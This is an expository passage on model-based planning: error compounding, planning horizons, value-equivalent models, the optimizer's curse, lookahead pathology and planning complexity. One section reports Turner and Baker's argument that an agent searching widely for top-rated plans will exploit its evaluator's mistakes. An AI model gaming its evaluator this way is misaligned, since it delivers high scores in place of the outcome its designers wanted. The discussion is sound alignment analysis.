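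This refines the earlier remark that optimistic errors correct themselves. Finding an optimistic error helps only if the corrected model still gives the agent something worth trying. A pessimistic error, such as a gate missing from the model, may never be discovered, because the agent has no reason to go where the gate is.

### Compounding error

The L1 distance is a poor measure of model error when states are positions or speeds. If a model's prediction of a robot hand's position is off by one millimetre, the predicted state counts as wrong, so the L1 distance is 2, the maximum. How much such an error matters depends on whether small differences grow.

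Suppose a model adds an error of 1 mm at every step. If the environment shrinks the difference between the predicted and real states by a fifth at each step, as it might with a pendulum settling to rest, the total error never exceeds 5 mm. If the difference carries over unchanged, the error is 20 mm after 20 steps. If it grows by a fifth at each step, as it might with a pole balanced on end, the error is about 190 mm after 20 steps. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version of the simulation lemma for deterministic environments. The agent's policy can also increase the error, because a policy that reacts strongly to small differences will choose different actions in the predicted and real states. The lemma's bound holds only if the combined growth factor from the environment and the policy, multiplied by the discount rate, stays below 1 per step.

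A rollout can also give a one-step model inputs unlike its training data. The model normally learns from real states, but after the first step of a rollout, its input is its own prediction, which may be a state that the real environment could never produce. Its next prediction may then be much worse than its measured accuracy would suggest.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how badly this can go in a simple video game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and hitting the column of a small moving bullseye earns another 10. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so it can't tell which way a bullseye is moving when the bullseye is in the middle of its target. It can predict everything else perfectly.

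This ought to be a minor limitation, since the player can score without hitting bullseyes. But the model with the lowest possible one-step error puts a bullseye in the wrong place, which produces an image unlike any in its training data. It then makes more mistakes in the next image, and after a few steps whole targets disappear, so an agent that plans with this model has no reason to shoot at them. Another model of the same type makes the same errors from real images, and so has the same one-step accuracy, but it recovers from them and is good enough for planning.

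Impossible states also cause trouble when a planner evaluates outcomes. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) points out that a reward function can be correct for every state that can occur and still give any value to one that can't.

Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the environment side by side, and to train the model to predict the next real state from its own mistaken prediction of the current one. He proves that, for deterministic environments and rollouts that choose actions without looking at the state, the error measured this way bounds the value error more tightly than ordinary one-step error does. In the game with moving bullseyes, agents whose models were trained this way learned to play well, while agents with conventionally trained models did not. When the bullseyes stayed still, so that a perfect model was possible, conventional training did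 better.

The method has a flaw in random environments. Suppose the environment and a perfect model each toss a fair coin, and each coin then stays as it landed. Half the time the two results differ. If the model's coin lands tails and the environment's lands heads, training penalises the model for correctly predicting that tails will stay tails.

Training can also become unstable. Once a target has vanished from a rollout, the model learns that targets appear from nowhere, which makes its later rollouts worse. Talvitie avoids this by training a separate model for each step of the rollout. With a single model, shorter training rollouts worked better in his experiments. Researchers who use learned models often keep rollouts short.

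### Predicting several steps at once

A *multi-step model* also avoids unfamiliar inputs, but in a different way. Asadi and colleagues train one function to predict the state after one action, another to predict it after two, and so on up to a horizon $H$. Every prediction starts from the real current state. The agent uses the intermediate predictions to determine which action its policy would take next, but never feeds them back into the model.

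In Asadi and colleagues' bound for an ordinary model, an error at the first step counts once for every later step it affects. With a horizon of eight, the errors count 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, or 28 in total. With a multi-step model, the error in each of the seven predictions counts once. This improves the bound only if predicting seven steps ahead directly isn't much harder than predicting one step. Asadi and colleagues show that, for the type of network they analyse, the difficulty grows slowly enough for the bound to improve, although part of the bound still grows with the square of the horizon.

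They tested the idea on three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Rollouts of up to eight steps helped the agent estimate the value of its actions. Over 100 runs on each problem, the multi-step model always did at least as well as the one-step model, and its long-range predictions were more accurate.

Learning $H$ functions takes $H$ times as much computation, though rollouts take about the same amount. The model also has to learn about sequences of actions instead of single actions. With two possible actions there are 256 sequences of eight, and with ten there are 100 million, so most of the sequences a planner might consider will be missing from the data.

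### How far ahead to plan with a poor model

If errors build up along a rollout, an agent with a poor model might do better by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this by separating two discount rates that are usually the same. The evaluation rate $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is part of the problem and determines how much later rewards really count. The agent uses the planning rate $\gamma$ in its calculations. A planning rate of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 10 steps, and a rate of 0.99 to about 100.

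The *planning loss* is the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best possible policy and the policy that is optimal under the estimated model and the planning rate. Both policies' values are measured in the real environment with the evaluation rate.

Suppose the agent knows the rewards and has seen $n$ results of each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the planning loss is at most

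$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\eta}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal for the known rewards under some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero when $\gamma$ reaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from the model's errors, which rises with $\gamma$. The best $\gamma$ for planning is usually between 0 and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and it rises with more data because more data shrinks only the second term.

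The count $|\Pi_\gamma|$ explains why this resembles *overfitting*, in which a learner with too many answers available picks one that fits chance features of its data. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the model predicts, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set. For ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. With more policies available, the planner is more likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

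The bound's functional form is more useful than the numbers it gives. For example, with ten states, two actions, $R_{\max}=1$, $\eta = 0.05$ and both rates at 0.99, it takes about 27 million samples of each state–action pair to guarantee a loss below 10 out of 100.

Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the states, and the evaluation rate was 0.99. For each problem, they generated data sets containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, 1,000 of each size. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with it at rates from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well the resulting plans performed in the true problem.

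The loss was typically lowest at an intermediate planning rate. The best rate rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but its average stayed below 0.65 even with the largest data sets. A rate of 0.65 gives a horizon of about three steps, although rewards a hundred steps away still matter in these problems. Choosing the rate by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and checking the plan against the rest, came close to the best fixed rate for each amount of data.

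The same pattern appeared with UCT, the tree search described earlier, in a problem where a rover looks for valuable rocks. The simulator was accurate, but the program could run only a limited number of simulations, so its estimates of possible futures were still rough. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

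### When a short horizon costs little

The random problems probably favour short horizons. Each action can take the agent to any of half the states, so its current choice has little effect on where it will be a few steps later. If an agent had to give up small rewards now for a large one forty steps away, a three-step horizon would fail no matter how little data the agent had.

A 2016 paper makes this more exact. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assume that the model is exact, so that the only loss comes from looking too short a distance ahead. One of their bounds depends on two features of the problem. Let $\kappa$ be the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is best for the short horizon. Let $\alpha$ be the largest amount of probability that the agent can shift between next states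 by changing its action. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,\kappa\,(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})\,(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}(1-\alpha))}.$$

If actions don't affect what happens next, $\alpha$ is zero and an agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. If all states are about equally good, $\kappa$ is small and it hardly matters where the agent ends up. With an evaluation rate of 0.99, a planning rate of 0.9 and $R_{\max} = 1$, the short-sightedness term in the 2015 bound is 90. If no two states differ in value by more than 1, the 2016 bound is at most 9. The 2016 bound falls to about 4.5 if actions can also shift at most 1% of the probability.

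Lefebvre and Durand (2025) combine the two lines of work in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. They split the planning loss into the loss that a short horizon would cause even with an exact model and the further loss from planning with an approximate one. They bound both parts using the differences in value between states and the effects of actions, counting those effects only in states where the policies being compared choose differently. Their bound is tighter than the 2015 one if the model is accurate enough, as it was in at least 80% of the random problems they tried.

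They also consider agents that can't observe the full state. In 10,000 random problems with ten states each, they merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. As they merged more, the best policy tended to stop changing at a shorter planning horizon. An agent that can't tell any states apart gains nothing from looking ahead.

In a separate test, agents learned to balance a pole on a cart without using a world model. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon worked best. With slightly noisy sensors, a shorter horizon could do better, and with very noisy sensors the agents couldn't learn the task at any horizon. The result fits the theory, but it is only indirect evidence about planning because these agents didn't plan with a model.

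### Value equivalence

Shortening the horizon limits the damage from a poor model. Another approach is to make the model's errors less harmful. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from training the model differently, since Lobel and Parr's bound can't be tightened. The usual training method makes the observed transitions as likely as possible under the model, without considering which errors matter to the agent. According to *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based* (2021), this method minimises a looser bound on the loss than methods that take values into account.

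The derivation of the simulation lemma uses the L1 distance only to bound the first sum, $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))V(s')$, which is the error in the expected value of the next state. If this sum is zero in every state, the policy's predicted value is exactly right, however large the L1 distance. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, Jamieson gives an exact form of the lemma, where the value error depends on the model's mistakes only through this sum.

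Christopher Grimm and colleagues call a model *value equivalent* to the environment if it gives the right values for a chosen set of policies. It may be wrong about anything that doesn't change those values. Suppose the can-collecting robot can go through the left door into a kitchen or the right door into a meeting room. Both rooms have three cans on average and are equally far from the charger, but the model swaps them. It predicts the wrong room with certainty for each door, so the L1 distance is 2. It still gives the true value of every policy that does the same thing in both rooms, and the robot collects as many cans as it would with a perfect model.

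Such a model can take much less data to learn. An agent needs about 740 samples to estimate the expected value of the next state to within 5% of its range with 95% confidence, whether there are ten possible next states or ten million. Estimating the probability of every next state would take far more data as the number of states grew. Jiang's method for repairing a model uses this fact, so the number of real attempts it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

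The model's error matters when the goal changes. If someone asks the robot to fill the kettle, it will plan a trip to the meeting room. A robot whose model had the rooms the right way round would only have needed to know the new reward. The error can also matter without a new goal, because a planner that improves its policy may produce one outside the set for which the model was reliable. For example, the model gives the wrong value for each door under a policy that searches the kitchen but ignores the meeting room.

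Adding policies and goals to the set leaves fewer models that qualify. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, in which an agent that must be competent at a very wide range of goals needs accurate transition probabilities. An agent with one fixed goal can instead predict the total reward of each candidate directly, without predicting any states. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that the loss is then at most twice the largest prediction error, with no factor for the length of the horizon. But long horizons may make the predictions harder to learn, and if the goal changes, the agent has no predicted states to re-evaluate.

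## When searching more makes decisions worse

A planner picks the option with the highest predicted value, and an option can rank highest because it is good or because the model overrates it. Comparing more options raises the chance of finding both good options and badly overrated ones. Extra search can therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on the kinds of error the planner makes.

### The optimizer's curse

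*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who takes value estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased (their errors average out to zero). Suppose three options are all worth 0 and the error in each estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is about 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average. With 30 options, the shortfall is about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the same mechanism to explain why online purchases tend to be worse than expected.

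Search can't help in that example because all the options are equally good. Suppose instead that the true values vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average an option is worth half its estimate. The best-looking of 10 options has an estimate of about 2.2 and is worth about 1.1. The best-looking of 1,000 has an estimate of about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. More search still leads to a better choice, but the disappointment doubles. Regret grows too, since an agent that knew the true values would get about 1.5 from 10 options and 3.2 from 1,000.

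The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results confirms. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two equally good options and the same errors as before. It falls to about 0.06 if one option is better by 3, because that option nearly always has the higher estimate, whatever its error.

The bias can build up in a decision tree because each choice between branches takes the highest of several estimates, and that maximum becomes one of the estimates in the choice before it. The backward calculation for the can-collecting robot takes a maximum at every step, so it would have this problem if its values were uncertain. Researchers have measured such overestimation in control tasks. A blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a paper on multilevel decision trees that appeared a year after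 Smith and Winkler's and overlaps considerably with it.

### Rare large errors

More search can lead to worse choices if a few estimates are very unreliable. Suppose one estimate in 1,000, at random, has an error with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, and the agent can't tell which ones.

| Options compared | Highest estimate, all errors small | Value of the choice, all errors small | Value of the choice, one estimate in 1,000 unreliable |
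|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | below 0.1 |

An agent that compares 10 options will rarely come across an unreliable estimate. One that compares 10,000 will come across about ten, and around half of those will be higher than every reliable estimate. The agent then picks an option with one of these high but unreliable estimates, and that option's true value is about what a random choice would give.

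The errors here have *heavier tails* than the true values, meaning extremely large errors are more common than equally extreme true values. Beyond some point, a higher estimate is therefore more likely to be a mistake. Learned models could easily make such errors in states unlike their training data. If the true values have the heavier tails instead, searching widely is much more worthwhile, because an extremely high estimate probably belongs to an extremely good option.

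### Shrinkage and pessimism

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge before choosing. Suppose that the true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, that the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and that both are normal. The best guess at the value of an option with estimate $x$ is then

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m).$$

This *shrinks* the estimate towards the mean, and it shrinks unreliable estimates most. If all the estimates are equally reliable, their order stays the same, so shrinkage corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice.

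Choosing the option with the highest estimate can also lead to a worse choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labelled 50. For each of the other nine, someone has rolled two 20-sided dice, subtracted one roll from the other, and added the result to the true number of coins. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of these nine boxes contains 45 coins, so an agent that takes the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than it would from the first box.

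The agent could have avoided this mistake by comparing the labels. The nine uncertain labels have a mean of about 48.6 and a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. With these numbers, the formula shrinks 60 to about 49, so the box with 50 coins is the better choice.

Shrinkage needs a prior, and another commenter found it unclear which one to use. An agent also has to know what kinds of error to expect. In the example with rare large errors, an agent that assumed all errors were small would halve every estimate and still make the same choice. An agent that knew one estimate in 1,000 was unreliable, without knowing which, would do much better. It would conclude that an estimate of 8 had a 99% chance of being unreliable, so it would prefer an option with an estimate of 4.6.

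*Pessimism* is a simpler remedy that doesn't need a full prior. Suppose the agent knows only that each estimate $x_i$ is within $w_i$ of the true value $v_i$. It can choose the option with the highest worst case, $x_i - w_i$. If $c$ is the option it chooses and $b$ is the best one, then

$$v_c \;\ge\; x_c - w_c \;\ge\; x_b - w_b \;\ge\; v_b - 2w_b.$$

The loss is at most $2w_b$, where $w_b$ is the uncertainty about the best option. Adding poorly understood options to the search raises this limit only if one of them is the best. An agent that instead chooses the option with the highest estimate could lose up to $w_b + w_c$, where $w_c$ is the uncertainty about the chosen option, and a large search is likely to select an option with a large $w_c$.

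Pessimism makes more sense for the final decision than for the search before it. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's essay recommends examining the most promising options most closely, to find out whether they are as good as they look. The commenter would then penalise only the uncertainty that remains at the end. The upper confidence bound in Monte Carlo tree search fits the first half of this advice, since it gives promising moves more simulations.

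A pessimistic agent, like the agent whose model lacks a gate, may never discover that an unfamiliar option is good. Pessimism also protects the agent only from errors within the limits it has assumed.

### Plans that exploit the evaluator

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue that the curse becomes extreme when an agent searches a vast space of plans for the one an evaluator rates highest. The evaluator can be the agent's own function for predicting, for example, how many diamonds a plan will produce, and doesn't have to be something in the world that the agent could tamper with. Any such function probably makes mistakes somewhere, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{20}$ plans of 20 steps. A thorough search would therefore find plans that score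 highly only because of the evaluator's mistakes.

The main example is a boy who only wants his mother to judge that he works hard and behaves well. She has a crush on his gym teacher and, without realising it, rates the boy more highly when he spends time near the teacher. As he gets better at predicting her ratings, he works less and spends more time at the gym. A boy who cared about hard work itself would have no reason to look for plans that exploit her bias.

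Turner and Baker accept that the curse is often mild. Someone choosing between three research projects may reject the best one because she was in a bad mood when she considered it, but such a mistake is rarely disastrous. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans himself, but he objects to searching the whole space of plans and to giving an agent the goal of getting high evaluations.

Wei Dai replied that an agent with a restricted search still picks the highest-rated plan among those it considers. People consider only a tiny fraction of possible ideas, yet some still join cults or invent crazy ideologies. Turner answered that other people have usually designed those ideas to win converts, though he accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought. Dai also gave the example of charitable funders, who receive many proposals written to impress them. They respond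 by making their evaluations more robust, not by concluding that evaluation is hopeless.

They also disagreed about competition. Dai expects an agent that doesn't maximise to lose to an otherwise equal agent that does. Turner thinks the maximiser would waste effort defending its evaluator against plans its own search produces. Another commenter suggested choosing plans at random, with higher-rated plans more likely to be chosen. Dai pointed out that if one plan's rating is far above the rest, the agent will still choose it nearly every time, as would happen in the example with rare large errors.

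The difference between wanting a result and wanting a high evaluation is also less clear than the story of the boy suggests. An agent that wants diamonds but has a slightly wrong idea of what they are might fill its warehouses with clear quartz. It would think it had found an efficient way to make diamonds, though its designers would say it was exploiting a mistake.

Turner and Baker's argument is strongest for a search that can reach any plan. An agent that chooses from a supply of ordinary plans is probably safer. If someone ran a face detector on 10,000 realistic photographs, the picture with the highest score would probably show a face. But if a program adjusted pixels to maximise the score, the result might look nothing like a face. However, an agent limited to ordinary plans will also miss good plans that are unlike any in its supply. How much search is safe depends on how common the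 exploitable mistakes are, which both sides argue about without offering measurements. In Go, at least, players have beaten very strong programs with unusual moves.

### Deeper search in game trees

The number of options also grows when a planner looks further ahead. In a two-player game, a planner using *minimax* search assumes that the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the planner. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, evaluates the positions there and works backwards, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

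Looking further ahead usually improves a program's play. But in the early 1980s, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which it led to worse decisions, an effect called *lookahead pathology* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). In these games, each final position is randomly assigned a win or a loss, independently of the others.

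A small calculation shows how minimax can amplify errors in such a game. Suppose that every position offers two moves and that the player to move can win 61.8% of positions at every level. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose also that the program misjudges 1% of the positions at its search limit.

One level up, the program recognises a lost position only if it judges both moves correctly, so its error rate for lost positions is about 2%. The error rate for won positions falls to about 0.8%, because about a quarter of them have two winning moves, and the program gets these wrong only if it misjudges both moves. At the next level, the players swap roles, so the larger error rate applies to the opponent's lost positions. After two levels, both rates are about 1.5%, and after ten they are between 7% and 8%. If the program's evaluations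 are equally accurate everywhere, it does better by evaluating positions close to the current one.

Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in 2010 and identified three factors. The first is the branching factor, the number of moves available in each position. If a program misjudges 1% of positions, a lost position with 30 moves has a 26% chance of looking won. The second is how similar the values of nearby positions are. When they are similar, a won position usually has several winning moves, so misjudging one of them does little harm. The third is how many different values the evaluation can give. A coarse evaluation often rates several moves equally, so the program has to guess between them. Nau and colleagues found the most pathology in games with many moves, little similarity and coarse evaluations.

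### Why chess mostly escapes

A chess position often has more than 30 legal moves, which should make pathology more likely. But nearby positions tend to have similar values, since a player who is a rook ahead will normally still be ahead a few moves later. Researchers had already built games in which each move has a value and the final result is the sum of the values of the moves played. In these games, positions that follow from the same position have correlated values, which was enough to remove the pathology.

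Chess programs also have fine-grained evaluations, and looking ahead often leads them to positions that are easier to judge. A sacrifice may be hard to judge when a player makes it, but much easier five moves later, when one side has lost its queen. Deeper search was a key reason the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Still, Nau and colleagues found pathology in certain parts of chess and in some variants of the board game kalah.

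### Monte Carlo tree search with too much exploration

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, can also get worse with more search. They tested it on *critical win-loss games*, in which every position is winning for one of the two players. Every move from a losing position loses. From a winning position, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move is a mistake with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. At a rate of 0, no move from a winning position is a mistake, and at a rate of 1, only one move is correct. A computer can generate these games as the search proceeds, so they can be extremely large.

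To find realistic critical rates, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled about 20,000 chess positions in each of four settings, after 10 or 36 single moves of random or strong play. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate who was winning in each position and after each legal move. In about 40–50% of positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to a correct move changed the winner. Later in the game, most positions had a critical rate below 0.1 or above 0.9.

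These measurements may exaggerate how unforgiving chess is. The model has no draws, so a position counts as won for whichever side Stockfish rates higher, even slightly. In a nearly equal position, many moves could change which side counts as winning even though the game would still be a draw with good play.

UCT can fail in these games because it rates a move by averaging the results of all the simulations that pass through it. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. The correct move leads to a won position and the mistake to a lost one, so the proportions of won positions immediately after the two moves differ by 1. This difference halves with each further level, because both players have had chances to make mistakes. Most positions are on the deepest levels, where the difference is smallest, so searching deeper brings the two moves' averages closer together. If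 the program visited every position once, the averages would differ by 0.43 with three levels of search and by only 0.01 with ten.

Normally, UCT concentrates on the moves that look best for each player, so its averages come to reflect good play. If the exploration constant $c$ is very large, it spreads its visits evenly instead. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, at a critical rate of 1, UCT with a budget of $N$ positions becomes pathological when

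$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}},$$

even if it evaluates every position perfectly. This threshold is about 330 for 100 positions and 233,000 for 10,000. Values around 1 are more usual, so the theorem says little about UCT in normal use.

The experiments are more informative because pathology appeared at much lower values of $c$. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, each 50 moves deep, for each combination of settings. They drew the evaluations from the scores that Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions when it doesn't look ahead. They measured how often UCT chose a correct first move after 10 to 100,000 iterations.

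At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and with larger values of $c$. At 0.5, it almost never happened. The results at a rate of 1 were similar in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep and with evaluations based on the board game Othello.

Minimax also became pathological, especially at critical rates of 0.7 or more. The evaluations were fine-grained, so pathology doesn't require coarse ones. On the random games from the 1980s, UCT showed little or no pathology, but these games had to be small enough to fit in memory.

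Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT eventually finds the right move still holds. But even with two moves per position, a 50-move game has about $10^{15}$ possible endings, and 100,000 iterations cover a tiny fraction of them.

### Worst-case convergence

The proof doesn't set a useful limit on how long UCT might take. In 2007, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed that this time can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

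A program might have to plan a path down a corridor with ten doors. The first door leads to a reward of 0.9, the second to 0.8, and so on down to 0, but the end of the corridor has a reward of 1. Almost everything the program learns at first suggests leaving by the first door. UCT keeps returning to moves that look bad, but less and less often. With $c = 1$, if a move's average stays 0.2 below the best, UCT needs about 500 million simulations to try it 500 times, and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ to try it 1,000 times. The program faces the same problem at the next door, with only the few simulations that got that far.

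Coquelin and Munos suggested more exploration as a remedy, but in critical win-loss games more exploration can cause pathology. Their worst case also requires a single best ending hidden among a huge number of poor ones. This is impossible in a two-player game, because a winning strategy must include an answer to every reply the opponent could make, and so leads to many winning endings.

### Path-finding, and the limits of synthetic trees

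Vadim Bulitko and colleagues reported pathology without an opponent, in single-agent search in 2003 and in path-finding in 2006. The optimizer's curse is one possible cause. Suppose a program looks some distance ahead, estimates how far each place it could reach is from the destination, and heads for the one with the lowest estimate. Looking further ahead gives it more places to compare, so the lowest estimate is more likely to be badly wrong. For example, the program might choose a place that is near the destination but on the wrong side of a river.

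In a synthetic tree, researchers know the correct move and can change one property at a time, so they can identify what causes pathology. In some tests, Nguyen and Ramanujan gave UCT the true value of every position. More search still led to worse decisions when $c$ was large, so evaluation errors can't have been the cause.

These trees can't show how common the problem is in practice. Nguyen and Ramanujan's games have the same critical rate and number of moves throughout, whereas chess mixes forgiving positions with unforgiving ones. Their simulated evaluations depend only on whether a position is won or lost, so they don't become more reliable after a blunder, as evaluations often would in chess. Deeper search therefore helps less than it would in a real game. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT becomes pathological in real applications, and they recommend that users plot decision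 quality against search effort for their own problem before relying on a larger search.

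## Dividing a problem into subproblems

A planner with an exact model and perfect evaluations can still fail because there are too many plans to check. With ten actions at every step, there are $10^{12}$ sequences of 12 steps. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need about 12 days to check them all, and more than 30,000 years to check all sequences of 18 steps.

Now suppose the planner knows two states on the way to the goal, so that the 12 steps fall into three stages of four. Each stage has $10^4$ possible sequences, so the planner has 30,000 to check in total, which takes 0.03 seconds. The longest stage largely determines the total. If the stages had two, two and eight steps, there would be about $10^8$ sequences. In a 1987 analysis, the computer scientist Richard Korf therefore measured a problem's difficulty by its *subgoal distance*, the number of steps from one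 subgoal to the next.

This saving assumes that the planner knows the subgoals, that it can reach each one from the one before, and that no later stage has to undo an earlier one. The planner may need only a rough idea of the subgoals. With 1,000 candidates for each of the two intermediate states, it would check about 20 million sequences, which would take 20 seconds.

Counting sequences overstates the problem, because many sequences lead to the same state and a planner with enough memory can examine each state once. There may still be far too many states to examine. Rubik's Cube has about $4 \times 10^{19}$ states, and Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, estimates that a computer trying a million twists a second would need 700,000 years on average to solve it by brute force.

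### How hard planning can get

Theorists have studied whether any method could avoid this growth in general. Many of their results concern *propositional STRIPS planning*, in which a state is a list of conditions that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can have any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The model is exact and the agent observes everything. Describing the stacking of 20 blocks this way takes 420 conditions, such as "block 3 is on block 7", and 7,600 actions.

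*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether such a planning problem has a solution is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Theorists generally expect them to need exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved it. Bylander shows that planning actions can imitate the steps of any computer with limited memory, so finding a plan is as hard as finding out whether that computer will accept its input. The result applies to every planner, including those that divide problems into parts.

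To show that moderate memory is enough, Bylander uses a method that divides the problem. With $n$ conditions there are $2^n$ states, so the shortest plan has fewer than $2^n$ steps. A program can pick a state as the halfway point and check whether half the steps lead there and the other half lead on to the goal. It checks each half by splitting it in the same way, and only has to remember about $n$ halfway points at once. Splitting a problem saves time only if the planner has some idea of where to split it, and this program has none, so it may have to try every state at every split, which takes far longer than visiting each state once.

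Planning can be hard even when every action is simple. It remains PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. It is still hard with one precondition and one effect, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact complexity of that case as an open question.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows that planning can be *undecidable* when the agent can't observe the full state and its horizon is unlimited. This means no program can always determine whether some plan has a better than, say, 60% chance of success, even if it knows all the probabilities. A program can try longer and longer plans and stop when it finds a good enough one, but if there isn't one, it may never find out.

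Discounting makes an approximate answer possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps contributes less than 0.003% of the maximum total reward, so a planner can ignore it. Madani and colleagues show that without discounting, even approximation is undecidable.

### What worst-case results leave open

These theorems mean that no method works quickly on every problem in the class, but most of the problems people want to solve may still be easy. Stacking blocks is easy, for example, because a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. With 20 blocks, this takes fewer than 40 moves and almost no search. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but an agent that accepts a somewhat longer plan avoids most of the difficulty.

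Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, found something similar in many of the standard test problems for planners. They define a problem's *width*, a number that limits how fast the search grows, and show that it is small in many test domains if the goal is a single condition. A simple search can then solve the problem in time that grows only moderately with its size. Most of the test problems have several goal conditions, so Lipovetzky and Geffner use the same search to order the conditions and achieve them one at a time. This works only if the conditions don't obstruct each other too much.

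### Means-ends analysis

Achieving goals one at a time is among the oldest ideas in artificial intelligence. The General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, used *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action's preconditions didn't hold, achieving them became a new subgoal. For the traveller who wants to be in Oxford tomorrow, a flight would reduce the distance. The flight leaves from the airport, so getting to the airport becomes the next subgoal.

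According to Korf, dividing a problem into subgoals works when they can be ordered so that the agent never has to undo one to achieve the next. He calls such subgoals *serializable*. Any solvable problem has some, since the agent can aim for a state one move closer to the goal, then one move closer again. But to recognise those states, it would need to know the exact distance to the goal from every state, which amounts to having solved the problem already.

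### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known failure of this approach, the *Sussman anomaly*, needs only three blocks. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

The natural subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C". If the planner starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts with B on C, it can do that in one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and the planner has to take B off C to free A. The table shows what happens if the planner takes the shortest route to each subgoal and returns to any subgoal it has undone.

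| Order | Moves | Number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Shortest plan | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

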